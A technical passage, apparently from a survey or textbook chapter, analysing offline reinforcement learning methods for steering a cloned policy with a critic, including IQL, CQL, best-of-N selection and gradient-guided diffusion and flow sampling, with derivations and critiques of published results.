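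Tilting the behaviour policy by this Q function and then stopping is one-step improvement. A second step would need the values of the new policy, which may take actions that are not in the dataset.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that on much of D4RL, one step of policy improvement beat the published results of iterative methods, which alternate between evaluating and improving a policy. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, proposed a similar algorithm as a baseline that iterative methods should outperform, and found it competitive on a subset of the same benchmark.

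Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why iteration causes trouble. The first is distribution shift, since the further the policy moves from the data, the harder it is to estimate its value from the data. The second is what they call iterative error exploitation, in which the critic is fitted to the same dataset and each round moves the policy further toward actions that the critic overvalues.

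Stopping after one step can miss a high reward. In the previous section's constructed two-step task, SARSA would value going right at only 0.5, so a strong tilt misses the reward of 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that iteration becomes worthwhile in similar conditions, when the behaviour is close to random but covers the environment well. The critic can then learn about good actions that the behaviour policy seldom takes in sequence.

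### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is meant to look further ahead using only the recorded data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts: a state value V learned from recorded actions, a Q function learned from V, and a policy that imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Methods that steer a cloned policy usually keep the first two parts and replace the third.

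The Q function moves toward r + γ·V(s′), so no a′ is needed. V(s) minimises the average, over recorded actions, of

weight · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where the weight is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. The minimiser is the τ-expectile, as defined by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the actions in the data.

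For two equally common actions worth 10 and 4, the average is 7, and the expectile is 8.2 at τ = 0.7 and 9.4 at τ = 0.9. The expectile is therefore less conservative than the average, though more conservative than the maximum. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which gives 0.7 as the typical setting, incorrectly describes the result as more conservative than a simple average.

The separate V network limits the upward bias of the asymmetric loss to the choice of action, while Q still averages over the outcomes that the environment produces. Applying the loss directly to r + γ·Q(s′, a′) would overvalue actions that happened to be followed by lucky outcomes.

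In the two-step task, IQL raises the value of going right from 0.5 to 1.09 at τ = 0.7, just above the 1 for going left, and to 3.2 at τ = 0.9. With the strong tilt (β = 0.1), the policy earns about 7.5 at τ = 0.7 and almost 10 at τ = 0.9, compared with about 1.06 using the behaviour policy's values.

Still, 1.09 is far below 10, and the shortfall compounds with each earlier state. If another state came before this one, with a 5% chance of the action that leads here and no reward for the others, IQL at τ = 0.7 would value that earlier state at 0.12. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that IQL passes back too little of the value of rare successes, which narrows the gap between good and ordinary actions in long tasks with few rewards.

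A higher τ reduces that shortfall but amplifies noise. Suppose all the recorded actions in a state are equally good and the critic's errors are normal with standard deviation 1. V is then too high by 0.34 at τ = 0.7 and by 0.86 at τ = 0.9. Maximising over ten actions would make it too high by 1.5, but even the smaller errors accumulate because V feeds into Q. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile cut IQL's total return by 16.2%. Some routine choices had similar effects. Removing reward normalisation reduced the return by 17.2%, and changing the policy's learning rate reduced it by 14.4%.

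IQL's losses use only actions from the data. This keeps large errors in Q at other actions out of the training targets, but the losses also do not correct those errors, whatever the value of τ. Steering can then move the policy to actions where Q was never corrected. Several steering methods also follow the gradient of Q with respect to the action, which the losses do not train directly.

An IQL critic is also not the value function of any policy a practitioner is likely to run. It assumes that later actions will be somewhat better than the behaviour policy's, but the steered policy's later actions may be better or worse than the critic assumes. Steering with an IQL critic is still a single step of improvement, but it starts from a higher value estimate, and the improvement theorem no longer strictly applies.

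### Combining several critics

A common precaution is to train several critics from different random initial weights and combine their outputs. Zhou and colleagues, like most users of IQL, train two and take the lower estimate. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower of two estimates is too low by 0.56σ on average, and the lowest of ten by 1.54σ. The mean of ten estimates is unbiased, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.32σ.

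A constant bias would not affect steering, because it would lower every action's estimated value equally. The minimum is useful because σ tends to grow away from the data, where the critics' estimates are less constrained, so taking the minimum works like a penalty on unfamiliar actions. The mean doesn't provide this penalty, but it is less noisy and its gradient changes smoothly, whereas the gradient of the minimum jumps wherever a different critic becomes the lowest.

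When the training target uses the minimum, its downward bias accumulates through the recursion. At γ = 0.99, a bias added at every update can grow to about a hundred times its size, or about twenty times with chunks of five actions. In IQL, the expectile's upward bias offsets some of this.

Neither rule helps with errors that all the critics share. In the one-state example of the previous section, every critic was a straight line by construction. Ten such critics, each fitted to plenty of data, would give almost identical estimates, and all of them would overrate large actions. Chen and Fleming used independent critics differently, with one critic during training and a separately trained one during sampling. In one case this cut the interquartile range of the scores by 86%, which means the scores were more consistent but not necessarily higher on average.

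### Bootstrapping on the policy's own actions

For the critic to predict the return of the policy that will run, the obvious choice is to sample a′ from that policy. Learning a value from another learned value is called bootstrapping. IQL and SARSA also bootstrap, but here the critic learns from value estimates for the policy's own actions. The critic therefore changes as the policy improves, so training is no longer limited to one step of improvement. However, the compounding overestimation described in the first section returns.

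Zhou and colleagues tested what a bootstrapped critic adds to Q-Guided Flow (QGF), their method for steering a cloned policy with a critic's gradient during sampling. They used an IQL critic for most experiments, then replaced it with one trained on actions from QAM, a method that trains a flow policy toward high value. Over 20 tasks with four seeds each, QGF did much better with the new critic. It also did better than QAM itself, which used a critic trained in the same way.

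Part of that gain may come from the change in ensemble rather than from bootstrapping, because the IQL critic took the minimum of two networks and its replacement took the mean of ten. An IQL critic that used the mean of ten networks would separate the two effects, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one. The new critic also required training a second, reward-seeking policy to supply a′, which gives up much of the simplicity of steering a clone. Because that second policy was QAM's, the critic still did not exactly estimate the steered policy's values.

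The policy that supplies a′ need not be the one that finally runs. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, trained chains of up to four policies. The first stayed close to the recorded actions, and each later one stayed close to the policy before it while seeking higher values. Only the first, most cautious policy supplied actions for the critic's targets. Their comparison was TD3+BC, which trains one policy to maximise the critic's value minus a squared distance from the recorded actions. On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, with a moderately aggressive total step size, the chain of four averaged 79.9 points and TD3+BC 41.9. (On this scale, 100 is roughly expert performance.)

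The chain itself may not explain the gains. In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues kept four policies but held the later ones close to the first instead of to their immediate predecessors, and the average score barely changed. It seems plausible that the gains came from taking a′ from a cautious policy. The first policy in the chain stayed closer to the recorded next actions than TD3+BC's policy did, even though the final policy moved further from them. But Choi and colleagues did not establish that the resulting critic was more accurate.

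They also added refinement stages to policies extracted from an IQL critic, which doesn't change with the policy. One version helped on a mixed-quality Hopper dataset. On expert data for two robots, it collapsed at a setting where a single stage did well, so further steps against an unchanging critic can evidently make the policy worse.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, bootstraps on the policy's actions but changes the critic's loss to hold down unfamiliar ones. It adds the penalty

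α · [ log( sum over actions of exp Q(s, a) ) − Q(s, recorded a) ]

For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral that the algorithm estimates from samples. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers the critic's highest value estimates. The second term raises the critic's estimate for the recorded action.

For a finite set of actions, one can see exactly what the penalty does. Let p(a) be the distribution proportional to exp Q(s, a), and give the critic's squared error a factor of one half. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

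Q(s, a) = target − α·( p(a)/μ(a) − 1 )

The penalty lowers the value of an action by 19α if μ takes it 1% of the time and p gives it a probability of 20%. It slightly raises the value of an action that μ takes more often than p does. If an action never occurs in the data, no squared error balances the penalty, so the loss keeps pushing the action's value down.

CQL's remaining error is therefore mostly a bias against rare actions, including good ones. In the earlier dataset, where 1% of the transitions came from an expert, CQL would underestimate the value of the expert's actions because they are rare, even if there were enough of them to value accurately.

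An α that is too large does more general damage. If the penalty completely dominates the loss, the minimum is at Q(s, a) = log μ(a | s) plus a constant. The critic then ranks actions by how common they are and contains no information about reward.

Lin and colleagues varied α on Cube Double, a task where a simulated robot arm moves two cubes. They counted an action as unusual if it fell outside a region containing about 95% of a clone's actions in the same state. Unusual actions were rarest at α = 2, but success was highest at α = 10. Larger penalties lowered success without making the actions more typical. Lin and colleagues think excessive conservatism compresses the range of values until the critic can barely separate good actions from bad. The limit log μ is probably not the full explanation, because a policy following it should have moved toward common actions.

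The sweep covers a single task, and the measure of unusualness depends on projecting the actions onto two dimensions. The policy was a Gaussian trained against the critic, not a steered clone. The values 2 and 10 depend on the reward scale and won't transfer to other tasks. The finding that the α that best keeps a policy near the data need not give the highest return seems likely to carry over.

Lin and colleagues also argue that a steered clone needs less of this protection, since a clone mostly produces actions near the data. They tested three critics without CQL's penalty. For each critic, they drew several actions from the same clone and ran the action with the highest value. One critic used IQL, and another used plain Q-learning, which has no protection against unfamiliar actions. The third, a transitive critic, learned values for long routes by combining the values of shorter ones.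 The table gives success rates in per cent, each averaged over five tasks.

| Environment | Clone alone | IQL | Plain Q-learning | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Large | 25 | 34 | 41 | 49 |
| HumanoidMaze-Medium | 7 | 50 | 33 | 61 |
| AntSoccer-Arena | 15 | 93 | 89 | 74 |
| Cube-Double | 6 | 79 | 61 | 26 |
| Scene-Play | 31 | 71 | 58 | 78 |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 1 | 84 | 87 | 54 |

Plain Q-learning improves on the clone in every environment, which supports the argument. Lin and colleagues also credit it with a gain of more than 200% over IQL on Puzzle, but that figure compares it with a policy trained jointly with an IQL critic. When both critics choose among the clone's actions, the scores are 87 and 84, and IQL is ahead in four of the six environments.

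### Which network needs more care

The same table is good evidence that the critic deserves most of the attention. Every critic in a row uses the same clone, but the success rate on Cube-Double ranges from 26% to 79% depending on the critic. No critic is best in every row. The scores for IQL and the transitive critic are somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues chose how many actions to draw for each task using the same seeds that they report.

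Zhou and colleagues compared the two networks more directly by varying how much data each was trained on. They first trained the clone on all the data and the critic on 100%, 50% or 25% of it, then steered with QGF. Giving the critic less data reduced performance on some tasks but not others. When they instead trained the critic on all the data and varied the clone's share in the same way, performance stayed about the same. Their explanation is that an accurate critic can correct a weaker clone, but an inaccurate one pushes even a good action in the wrong direction.

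This is only moderate evidence for working on the critic first, because it comes from one steering method in simulation and the clone was never really short of data. The main experiments used datasets of 100 million transitions, and even a quarter of that is far more than the one to three million in the benchmark's default datasets. A clone trained on a few hundred human demonstrations could behave quite differently. The result also doesn't conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that the extraction method often matters more than the value-learning method, since Zhou and colleagues held the extraction method fixed.

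The clone may also matter more with other steering methods than with QGF, which can push an action beyond what the clone would have produced by itself. If a method only selects among the clone's own samples, no critic can choose a good action that the clone never produces. Lin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method.

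## Drawing several actions and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling steers a clone without computing gradients or further training. The clone draws N actions for the current state, the critic scores them, and the program executes the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 the clone runs unchanged, and a larger N gives the critic more influence.

Gao and colleagues credit two papers with introducing the method to offline reinforcement learning with diffusion policies, but the idea is older. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm generated several actions, perturbed them slightly, and picked the best. EMaQ, a method from 2021, picked the best of several actions from a clone that was not a diffusion model.

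Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, use a softer rule than best-of-N. They draw candidates from a diffusion clone, then pick one with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). With unlimited candidates this samples exactly from the tilted policy, and as β falls to zero it becomes best-of-N. They illustrate the benefit with a car that starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward at either. Full throttle in either direction is always optimal, and the dataset has about as many trips left as right. Their method scored 100, while IQL with a Gaussian policy scored 15.7. When they deleted the trips to the left, both scored 100.

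*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) trains the critic with IQL, separately from the clone, and combines the two only when the policy runs. It also identifies the policy that an IQL critic evaluates. V(s) is the average of Q under this policy, which multiplies the probability of each action above V(s) by τ and of each action below it by 1 − τ, then renormalises. For two equally common actions worth 10 and 4, with τ = 0.7, the policy takes the better action 70% of the time and averages 8.2, which matches the expectile in the previous section. Resampling the clone's actions with those weights gives samples from this policy, but executing the highest-scoring action worked better in the paper's experiments, probably because the resampled policy still sometimes takes a poor action.

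IDQL scored a total of 474.6 on six D4RL ant-maze datasets, compared with 378.0 for IQL with its usual Gaussian policy and 418.5 for the method of Wang, Hunt and Zhou, which trains a diffusion policy to seek high values. On nine locomotion datasets, the totals were 739.2 for IDQL, 692.4 for IQL and 791.2 for Wang, Hunt and Zhou's method. Selection therefore improved on the Gaussian policy in both groups, but it beat the diffusion policy trained to seek high values only in the mazes.

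### How far selection moves the policy

Fix a state and let u be the share of the clone's actions that the critic scores below action a. For a to win, the clone must draw it in one of N places, and the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. If the critic never gives two actions the same score, the resulting policy is

π_N(a | s) = μ(a | s)·N·u^(N−1)

where μ now stands for the clone. Its KL divergence from the clone is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over winning actions, or log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. A winner's u has density N·u^(N−1) between 0 and 1, and integrating log u against that density gives −1/N. Hence

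KL(π_N ‖ μ) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 0.19 nats for two draws, 0.64 for four, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.91 for a thousand. It is smaller if some actions tie.

The formula includes neither the critic nor the reward scale. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling the rewards has no effect, whereas it would change an exponential tilt at fixed β. The drawback is that best-of-N moves equally far from the clone in every state. Where all the actions are about equally good, the ranking is mostly critic error, yet best-of-N still moves 1.84 nats from the clone at N = 16. The exponential tilt would stay near the clone in such a state.

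The weight N·u^(N−1) is at most N, so selection can multiply an action's probability by no more than N, however badly the critic overrates it. An action that the clone cannot produce keeps a probability of zero. But the limit rises with N. Suppose the clone takes a harmful action 1% of the time and the critic wrongly ranks it first. Best-of-4 executes it about 4% of the time, best-of-16 about 15%, and best-of-100 about 63%.

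Some of these rare actions may come from flaws in the clone rather than from the dataset. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a diffusion clone built on a plain network produced many outliers on two-dimensional toy data, and they warn that a critic may overestimate the value of these outliers. In their D4RL experiments, raising N lowered the plain network's total score, especially in the mazes. A residual network with layer normalisation produced fewer outliers on the toy data, and with this network a larger N improved the locomotion scores and made little difference in the mazes.

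### Best-of-N in the one-state example

The constructed example with a straight-line critic shows how gains turn into losses. The clone is a standard normal distribution and the critic always scores larger actions higher, so best-of-N executes the largest of N normal draws. The figures below were also calculated by hand.

| N | KL (nats) | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
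| 4 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.99 | 0.58 |

The true value peaks at about 0.94 near N = 30. It then falls slowly, because the largest of N normal draws grows slowly with N. It would take roughly 50,000 draws for the value to fall back to the clone's.

An exponential tilt with the same KL as best-of-16 has a predicted value of 1.67 and a true value of 0.75. No policy with that KL can have a higher predicted value, so the tilt's is at least as high as best-of-16's. Best-of-16 has a higher true value because its actions are less spread out, with a variance of 0.30 compared with the tilt's 1, and spread lowers the expected true value here. If the true value function had a different shape, the tilt could have the higher true value.

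Drawing few candidates also limits the softer rule of Chen and colleagues. At β = 0.25, half of the exact tilt's actions exceed 4, but only about one in a thousand sets of 32 draws from the clone contains such an action. A program using their rule with 32 candidates would almost never take the actions that ruin the exact tilt, even with β set far too low.

### Reranking a frozen clone

Lin and colleagues tested selection on 30 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench, five in each of six environments. They trained a behaviour-cloned flow policy for a million steps and froze it, trained a critic separately for another million, and used the critic to choose among up to 32 of the cloned policy's actions. With an IQL critic, this method averaged 68.49% success, compared with 47.89% for a flow policy trained jointly with an IQL critic. The cloned policy alone averaged about 14%.

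The critic's ranking accounts for the gain over the clone. On Cube-Double, the clone succeeded 7.2% of the time. Drawing 32 of its actions and picking one at random gave 6.7%, but drawing only two and keeping the one the IQL critic ranked higher gave 69.3%.

One extra draw can have a large effect because a small preference repeated at every step adds up. A walker that steps toward its goal half the time and away from it half the time makes no progress on average after 100 steps. If it draws two candidate steps each time and takes the better one, it moves toward the goal three quarters of the time and is on average 50 steps closer after 100 steps.

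The comparison with joint training is harder to interpret because the jointly trained policy produced one action per state, while the frozen clone produced several. Lin and colleagues separated the effect of the training method from that of the number of actions on Puzzle-4x4 by using the critic to rerank both policies' actions. Success rates are in per cent.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
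|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen clone | 0 | 32 | 64 | 76 | 78 | 76 |
| Jointly trained policy | 32 | 64 | 72 | 65 | 69 | 66 |

Reranking alone raised the jointly trained policy from 32% to as much as 72%. The clone's best result was only six points higher, and the two results had standard deviations of about eight and eleven points. With two or four candidates, the clone scored lower than the jointly trained policy. In this environment, most of the reported gain seems to come from reranking rather than from training the policy without the critic.

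Joint training can also beat reranking when it uses a different critic. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains its critic to identify which goals tend to follow from an action, reached 88% on AntMaze-Large and 69% on HumanoidMaze-Medium, compared with 49% and 61% for the best reranked clones. Contrastive reinforcement learning scored much lower on the other four environments, averaging 42.5% over all six.

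### Whether selection avoids the trade-off

Lin and colleagues also argue that a frozen clone avoids the trade-off between keeping to actions the data cover and choosing actions with high predicted value. They are right that training can push a policy away from the data. They measured how often three diffusion policies produced actions outside a region meant to contain 95% of a clone's actions. The share was 6.8% for a pure clone, 16.8% for a policy trained to maximise the critic's estimate, and 31.3% for one trained to favour actions with high advantages. The critic cannot cause this drift in a frozen clone, because it is not used to train the clone.

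However, these measurements were taken without reranking, and reranking changes the executed actions even when the clone stays fixed. Suppose 5% of the clone's actions fall outside the region and the critic scores all of them above the actions inside it. Best-of-8 would then execute an outside action 34% of the time, more often than the worst of the three trained policies, and best-of-32 would do so 81% of the time. A good critic would rank far fewer of them that highly, but freezing the clone does not guarantee this.

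N therefore sets the trade-off that selection is supposed to avoid, and the results on Cube-Double are consistent with this. The success rate with the IQL critic rose from 5% with one draw to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. With a transitive critic, it peaked at 26%, also with four draws, then fell to 11%. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to the greater number of unfamiliar actions among more draws, since the critic often overestimates their value.

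Changing N requires no retraining, whereas changing the penalty in a jointly trained method usually means training the policy again. But Lin and colleagues chose N for each task by running candidate values in the simulator, and a hospital or factory with only a fixed dataset can't do this safely.

The best N also varied widely across tasks. For the IQL critic, it was between 4 and 32 on the Puzzle tasks but 1 on three of the five AntMaze tasks, where selection brought no benefit. On one of those three, the clone scored 24% when tested on its own and 11% when tested as best-of-1. The two should be almost the same policy, so a ten-point difference on a single task may be weak evidence about the critic.

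### The cost of drawing more actions

A program can draw all N candidates in parallel, so the delay grows much less than the amount of computation. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Cube-Double, going from the clone alone to best-of-32 increased the arithmetic about 40-fold, from 0.011 to 0.434 billion operations per decision, while the median delay rose only from 0.31 to 0.44 milliseconds. These networks were small and left the graphics processor with spare capacity. A robot policy with billions of parameters would probably slow down much more.

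Selection is also inefficient when an action has many parts. Suppose a chunk contains five motor commands and each is good half the time, independently of the others. Only one chunk in 32 is good throughout, so 16 draws include one 40% of the time. The critic's gradient, by contrast, can improve all five commands at once.

Zhou and colleagues compared best-of-N with QGF, their gradient-guided sampler, on 20 tasks with chunks of five actions. Best-of-4 from the clone did worse than QGF, and best-of-16 did slightly better. Best-of-4 from QGF did as well as best-of-16 from the clone, so gradient guidance and best-of-N can complement each other.

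They also report that best-of-N takes "orders of magnitude" more computation than QGF, which is hard to reconcile with a rough count from their own settings. The clone and the critic are the same size, the sampler takes ten steps, and there are two critics. If each network evaluation counts as one unit and each gradient as one more, best-of-16 takes 16 × (10 + 2) = 192 units. QGF takes 10 units for the clone and 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 for the critics, or 50 in total. Best-of-16 therefore takes about four times as much computation as QGF, and best-of-4, at 48 units, takes about the same. The count ignores implementation details. It also leaves out QGF's disadvantage in timing, since its ten critic gradients must run one after another while the N draws can run in parallel.

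### Why a large N fails with an imperfect critic

The chi-squared ceiling from the section on targets limits how much best-of-N can overestimate its own value. Averaging the squared weight over the clone's actions gives

1 + χ² = N²/(2N − 1)

which is close to N/2 when N is large. If ε is the critic's root-mean-square error on the clone's actions, the predicted value can therefore exceed the true value by at most about ε·√(N/2). To keep this ceiling fixed while quadrupling N, one would have to halve the critic's error.

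*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that damage of this order can really happen. The paper concerns language models, where a reward model chooses among N responses to a prompt. It constructs problems in which the chosen response falls short of the best policy's expected reward by more than

(1 − e⁻³)·√(N·ε²/32)

or about 0.17·ε·√N. The proof relies on a response with a probability of at least 3/N under the original model. N draws include this response more than 95% of the time, and whenever they do, best-of-N suffers a large loss.

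A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a reward model can look accurate and still cause this. Suppose 99% of responses have a true reward of 0.9, which the reward model predicts exactly. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model scores them 1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.1. Best-of-4 picks a worthless response 4% of the time and earns 0.86 on average. Best-of-300 picks one 95% of the time and earns 0.04 on average, whereas a single draw from the original model would earn 0.89.

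Drawing too few responses can also fail, because a rare good response may not be among them. The best N balances these two risks and depends on how accurate the reward model is and how often the original model produces good responses. The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that every reward model will fail at a large N. In the one-state example, the gap between predicted and true value at N = 1,000 is 2.4, well below the ceiling of 7.9.

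*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* fixes this with an algorithm in which N does not control the strength of the steering. The algorithm uses its N draws to sample from the chi-squared policy described earlier. It first uses their scores to estimate that policy's normalising constant, ν, then goes through the draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its chi-squared weight. Once β is fixed, extra draws only bring the output closer to the same target policy, and the paper proves that performance does not degrade as N grows.

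In the simplified problem with β = 0.1, this target policy picks a worthless response 2% of the time and earns 0.88, however many draws the program makes. The softer rule of Chen and colleagues would also rarely pick a worthless response, doing so 2.7% of the time at the same β. The chi-squared rule's advantage is in the worst cases described earlier. Someone still has to choose β for both rules, and the theorem for the chi-squared rule covers only a single response to a prompt, not a robot whose errors accumulate over hundreds of decisions.

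## Guiding the sampler with the critic's gradient

Gradient guidance changes the action while the clone is sampling it, whereas best-of-N chooses among finished actions. At each sampling step, the program computes which small change to the action would raise the critic's value fastest and adds some of that change to the clone's own step.

The starting point is the tilted policy's score, which the section on targets gave for a finished action a:

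∇ log π*(a | s) = ∇ log μ(a | s) + ∇Q(s, a)/β

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action and μ now stands for the clone. It looks as if the sampler only has to add the two terms.

### Why the formula fails for noisy actions

The sampler starts from noise, and at each step it needs the score of the *noisy* actions that the tilted policy would give rise to. Let μ_t(a_t | s) be the density of noisy actions at time t when the clean actions come from the clone, and let π_t(a_t | s) be the density when they come from the tilted policy. The noise is the same in both cases, so

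π_t(a_t | s) = ∫ p(a_t | a)·μ(a | s)·exp(Q(s, a)/β) da / Z(s)

By Bayes' rule, p(a_t | a)·μ(a | s) equals μ_t(a_t | s) times the probability of a given a_t. Therefore

π_t(a_t | s) = μ_t(a_t | s)·E[ exp(Q(s, a)/β) | a_t ] / Z(s)

The expectation is over the clean actions that could have produced a_t under the clone. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

∇ log π_t(a_t | s) = ∇ log μ_t(a_t | s) + ∇ log E[ exp(Q(s, a)/β) | a_t ]

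Lu, Chen and colleagues derived this result in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They call the logarithm of the expectation, up to its sign, the intermediate energy. At t = 1 the action is clean and the last term is ∇Q(s, a)/β. At t = 0 the noisy action carries no information about the clean one, so the expectation is constant and the exact correction is zero. The plain gradient ∇Q(s, a_t)/β doesn't shrink to zero in this way, and at t = 0 it depends on the critic's output for pure noise. Gao and colleagues give the same expression in their survey and describe the plain gradient as biased at intermediate steps.

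Suppose that for the robot arm from the first section, passing the post on the right is worth 10, passing on the left is worth 4, and β = 2. Let p be the probability that the current noisy action came from the right-hand cluster. The exact term is then log[ p·e⁵ + (1 − p)·e² ]. Its derivative with respect to p is 9.8 when p is 5%, 1.8 when p is 50% and 1.0 when p is 95%. Exact guidance therefore pushes the sampler much harder when it is heading for the worse side than when it is heading for the better one.

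Many methods replace this term with something simpler. Some use the average of Q(s, a)/β over the possible clean actions, which in this example rises at a rate of 3 whatever p is. Others use the critic's value at the *average* clean action. When p is 50%, that action is in the middle, where the post is and the dataset has no actions. Lu and colleagues prove that neither substitute gives exact samples from the tilted policy.

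### Learning the exact correction

Lu and colleagues propose contrastive energy prediction, which trains an extra network f(s, a_t, t) whose gradient gives the exact correction. The method needs several actions for each state, but a dataset with continuous states usually has only one, so the trained clone generates K actions for each recorded state.

In each training step, the critic scores these K clean actions, and a softmax of Q/β turns the scores into target proportions. For two actions with Q-values of 10 and 4 at β = 2, the targets are 95% and 5%. The program then adds noise to all K actions at the same level t, and f scores the noisy versions. A second softmax turns those scores into predicted proportions, and a cross-entropy loss moves the predictions toward the targets.

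The network receives only noisy actions. Noisy versions of good and bad actions overlap, so the best it can do is score each noisy action by the logarithm of the average exp(Q/β) over the clean actions that could have produced it, plus a constant that vanishes in the gradient. Lu and colleagues prove that f's gradient is exact given unlimited data and network capacity, but their theorem is for targets that are not normalised to sum to one. They used normalised targets, which are biased at finite K, because training was much more stable.

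Lu and colleagues' method, which draws only one candidate action, averaged 86.6 over five seeds on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. They also reran the method of Wang, Hunt and Zhou, which scored 86.3 with 50 candidates and 75.6 with one. On six ant-maze datasets, Lu and colleagues' method averaged 78.3, compared with 74.2 for Chen and colleagues' resampling from 32 candidates and 63.0 for IQL. These comparisons are between whole algorithms with different critics, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from exact guidance.

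The guidance is also exact only for the β used in training. In the robot-arm example with p at 50%, reducing β from 2 to 1 raises the exact rate from 1.81 to 1.99, but doubling the output of a network trained at β = 2 would give 3.62. If a practitioner scales up a trained guidance network's output, the samples therefore generally no longer come from any tilted policy.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the contrastive loss with an approximate formula. They treat the critic as a straight line around some action ā and assume that the clean actions behind a_t follow a normal distribution. Its mean m is the clone's own estimate of the clean action, and its variance σ² depends only on the noise level. The expectation then has a closed form:

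log E[ exp(Q/β) | a_t ] ≈ Q(ā)/β + ∇Q(ā)·(m − ā)/β + σ²·‖∇Q(ā)‖²/(2β²)

A network learns to output this quantity, and the network's gradient guides the sampler. The formula is exact in the one-state example, where the cloned policy is a normal distribution and the critic is linear. It is a poor approximation for the robot arm, because a normal distribution that covers both clusters also covers the post.

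Hu and colleagues also rescale the guided score to the length of the clone's score, so that guidance changes only its direction. This was meant to make performance depend less on the guidance strength. They report beating most baselines across more than 30 D4RL tasks. But the rescaled sampler no longer targets the tilted policy. In one dimension, for example, a score has only a sign and a length, so guidance would have no effect except where it reversed the sign.

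*Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar, 2025) describes a third method, which needs no separate guidance network. The method appends each action's weight, such as exp(Q/β), to the action vector and trains a single diffusion model on the longer vector. The model's estimate of the clean vector then includes the expected weight. The logarithm of this expected weight is the intermediate energy, so its gradient is the exact guidance for the longer vector.

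This is exact for a perfectly trained model, and Tagle and colleagues report D4RL results on par with the best existing methods. However, the critic must be trained before the diffusion model, because its values are part of the diffusion model's training data, and changing β requires retraining the diffusion model. Their D4RL experiments also used a milder weight in place of the exponential, one that varies smoothly between 1 − τ and τ. At τ = 0.9, this weight can raise one action's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of nine.

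### Four ways to use an ordinary critic

The remaining methods accept some error in return for simplicity. Zhou and colleagues compare four of them with their own.

The simplest way to guide the sampler is to evaluate the critic's gradient at the noisy action, ∇Q(s, a_t), as the 2025 method QFQL does. But the critic learned only from clean actions, and a noisy action may not even be a valid motor command. Even a perfect critic wouldn't fully solve this. Zhou and colleagues tested a one-dimensional sampler with three clusters of actions and a critic equal to minus the squared distance from the best action. The guided sampler missed the best action at every guidance strength they tried. One likely reason is that a noisy action on its way to a clean action a should be near t·a, but this critic pulls it toward a from the start.

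Another approach trains a second critic on noisy actions. Zhou and colleagues train theirs, RobustQ, to predict the original critic's value for the clean action from the noisy one. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average Q over the possible clean actions. Training on noisy actions solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the average Q is one of the inexact substitutes that Lu and colleagues identified.

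Backpropagation through the sampler is another way to avoid giving the critic noisy actions. From a_t, the program runs the clone through all its remaining steps, evaluates the critic on the finished action, and differentiates that value with respect to a_t. With ten steps, this takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 evaluations of the clone and a backward pass through each. Zhou and colleagues consider this method more principled than the noisy-action gradient, but they found that it became unstable in some one-dimensional examples at high guidance strengths. It is also inexact because it uses only the one finished action that the deterministic flow produces from a_t, while the intermediate energy averages over all the clean actions that could have produced a_t when noise was added.

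The last option, GradStep, lets the cloned policy finish sampling an action, then takes a few small gradient steps to increase the critic's value estimate for that action. The critic only evaluates actions close to the clone's, at least at first, but no term in these steps pulls the action back toward the data.

### Q-Guided Flow

QGF estimates the finished action from the velocity the flow clone has already computed, then takes the critic's gradient at that estimate. Its inputs are the state s, the clone's velocity network v, the critic Q, a guidance strength w and a step size δ, which is 0.1 when sampling takes ten steps.

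1. Draw a_0 from standard Gaussian noise and set t = 0.
2. Compute the velocity v = v(a_t, t, s).
3. Estimate the clean action: â = a_t + (1 − t)·v.
4. Compute the critic's gradient at that estimate: g = ∇Q(s, â), differentiating with respect to â.
5. Take the guided step: a_{t+δ} = a_t + δ·(v + w·g).
6. Increase t by δ and return to line 2, until t = 1. Execute the final action.

Line 3 takes a single Euler step to the end of the path. If the velocity network is exact, â is the average of the clean actions that could have produced a_t. Computing â requires no extra network evaluation, since line 5 uses the same velocity.

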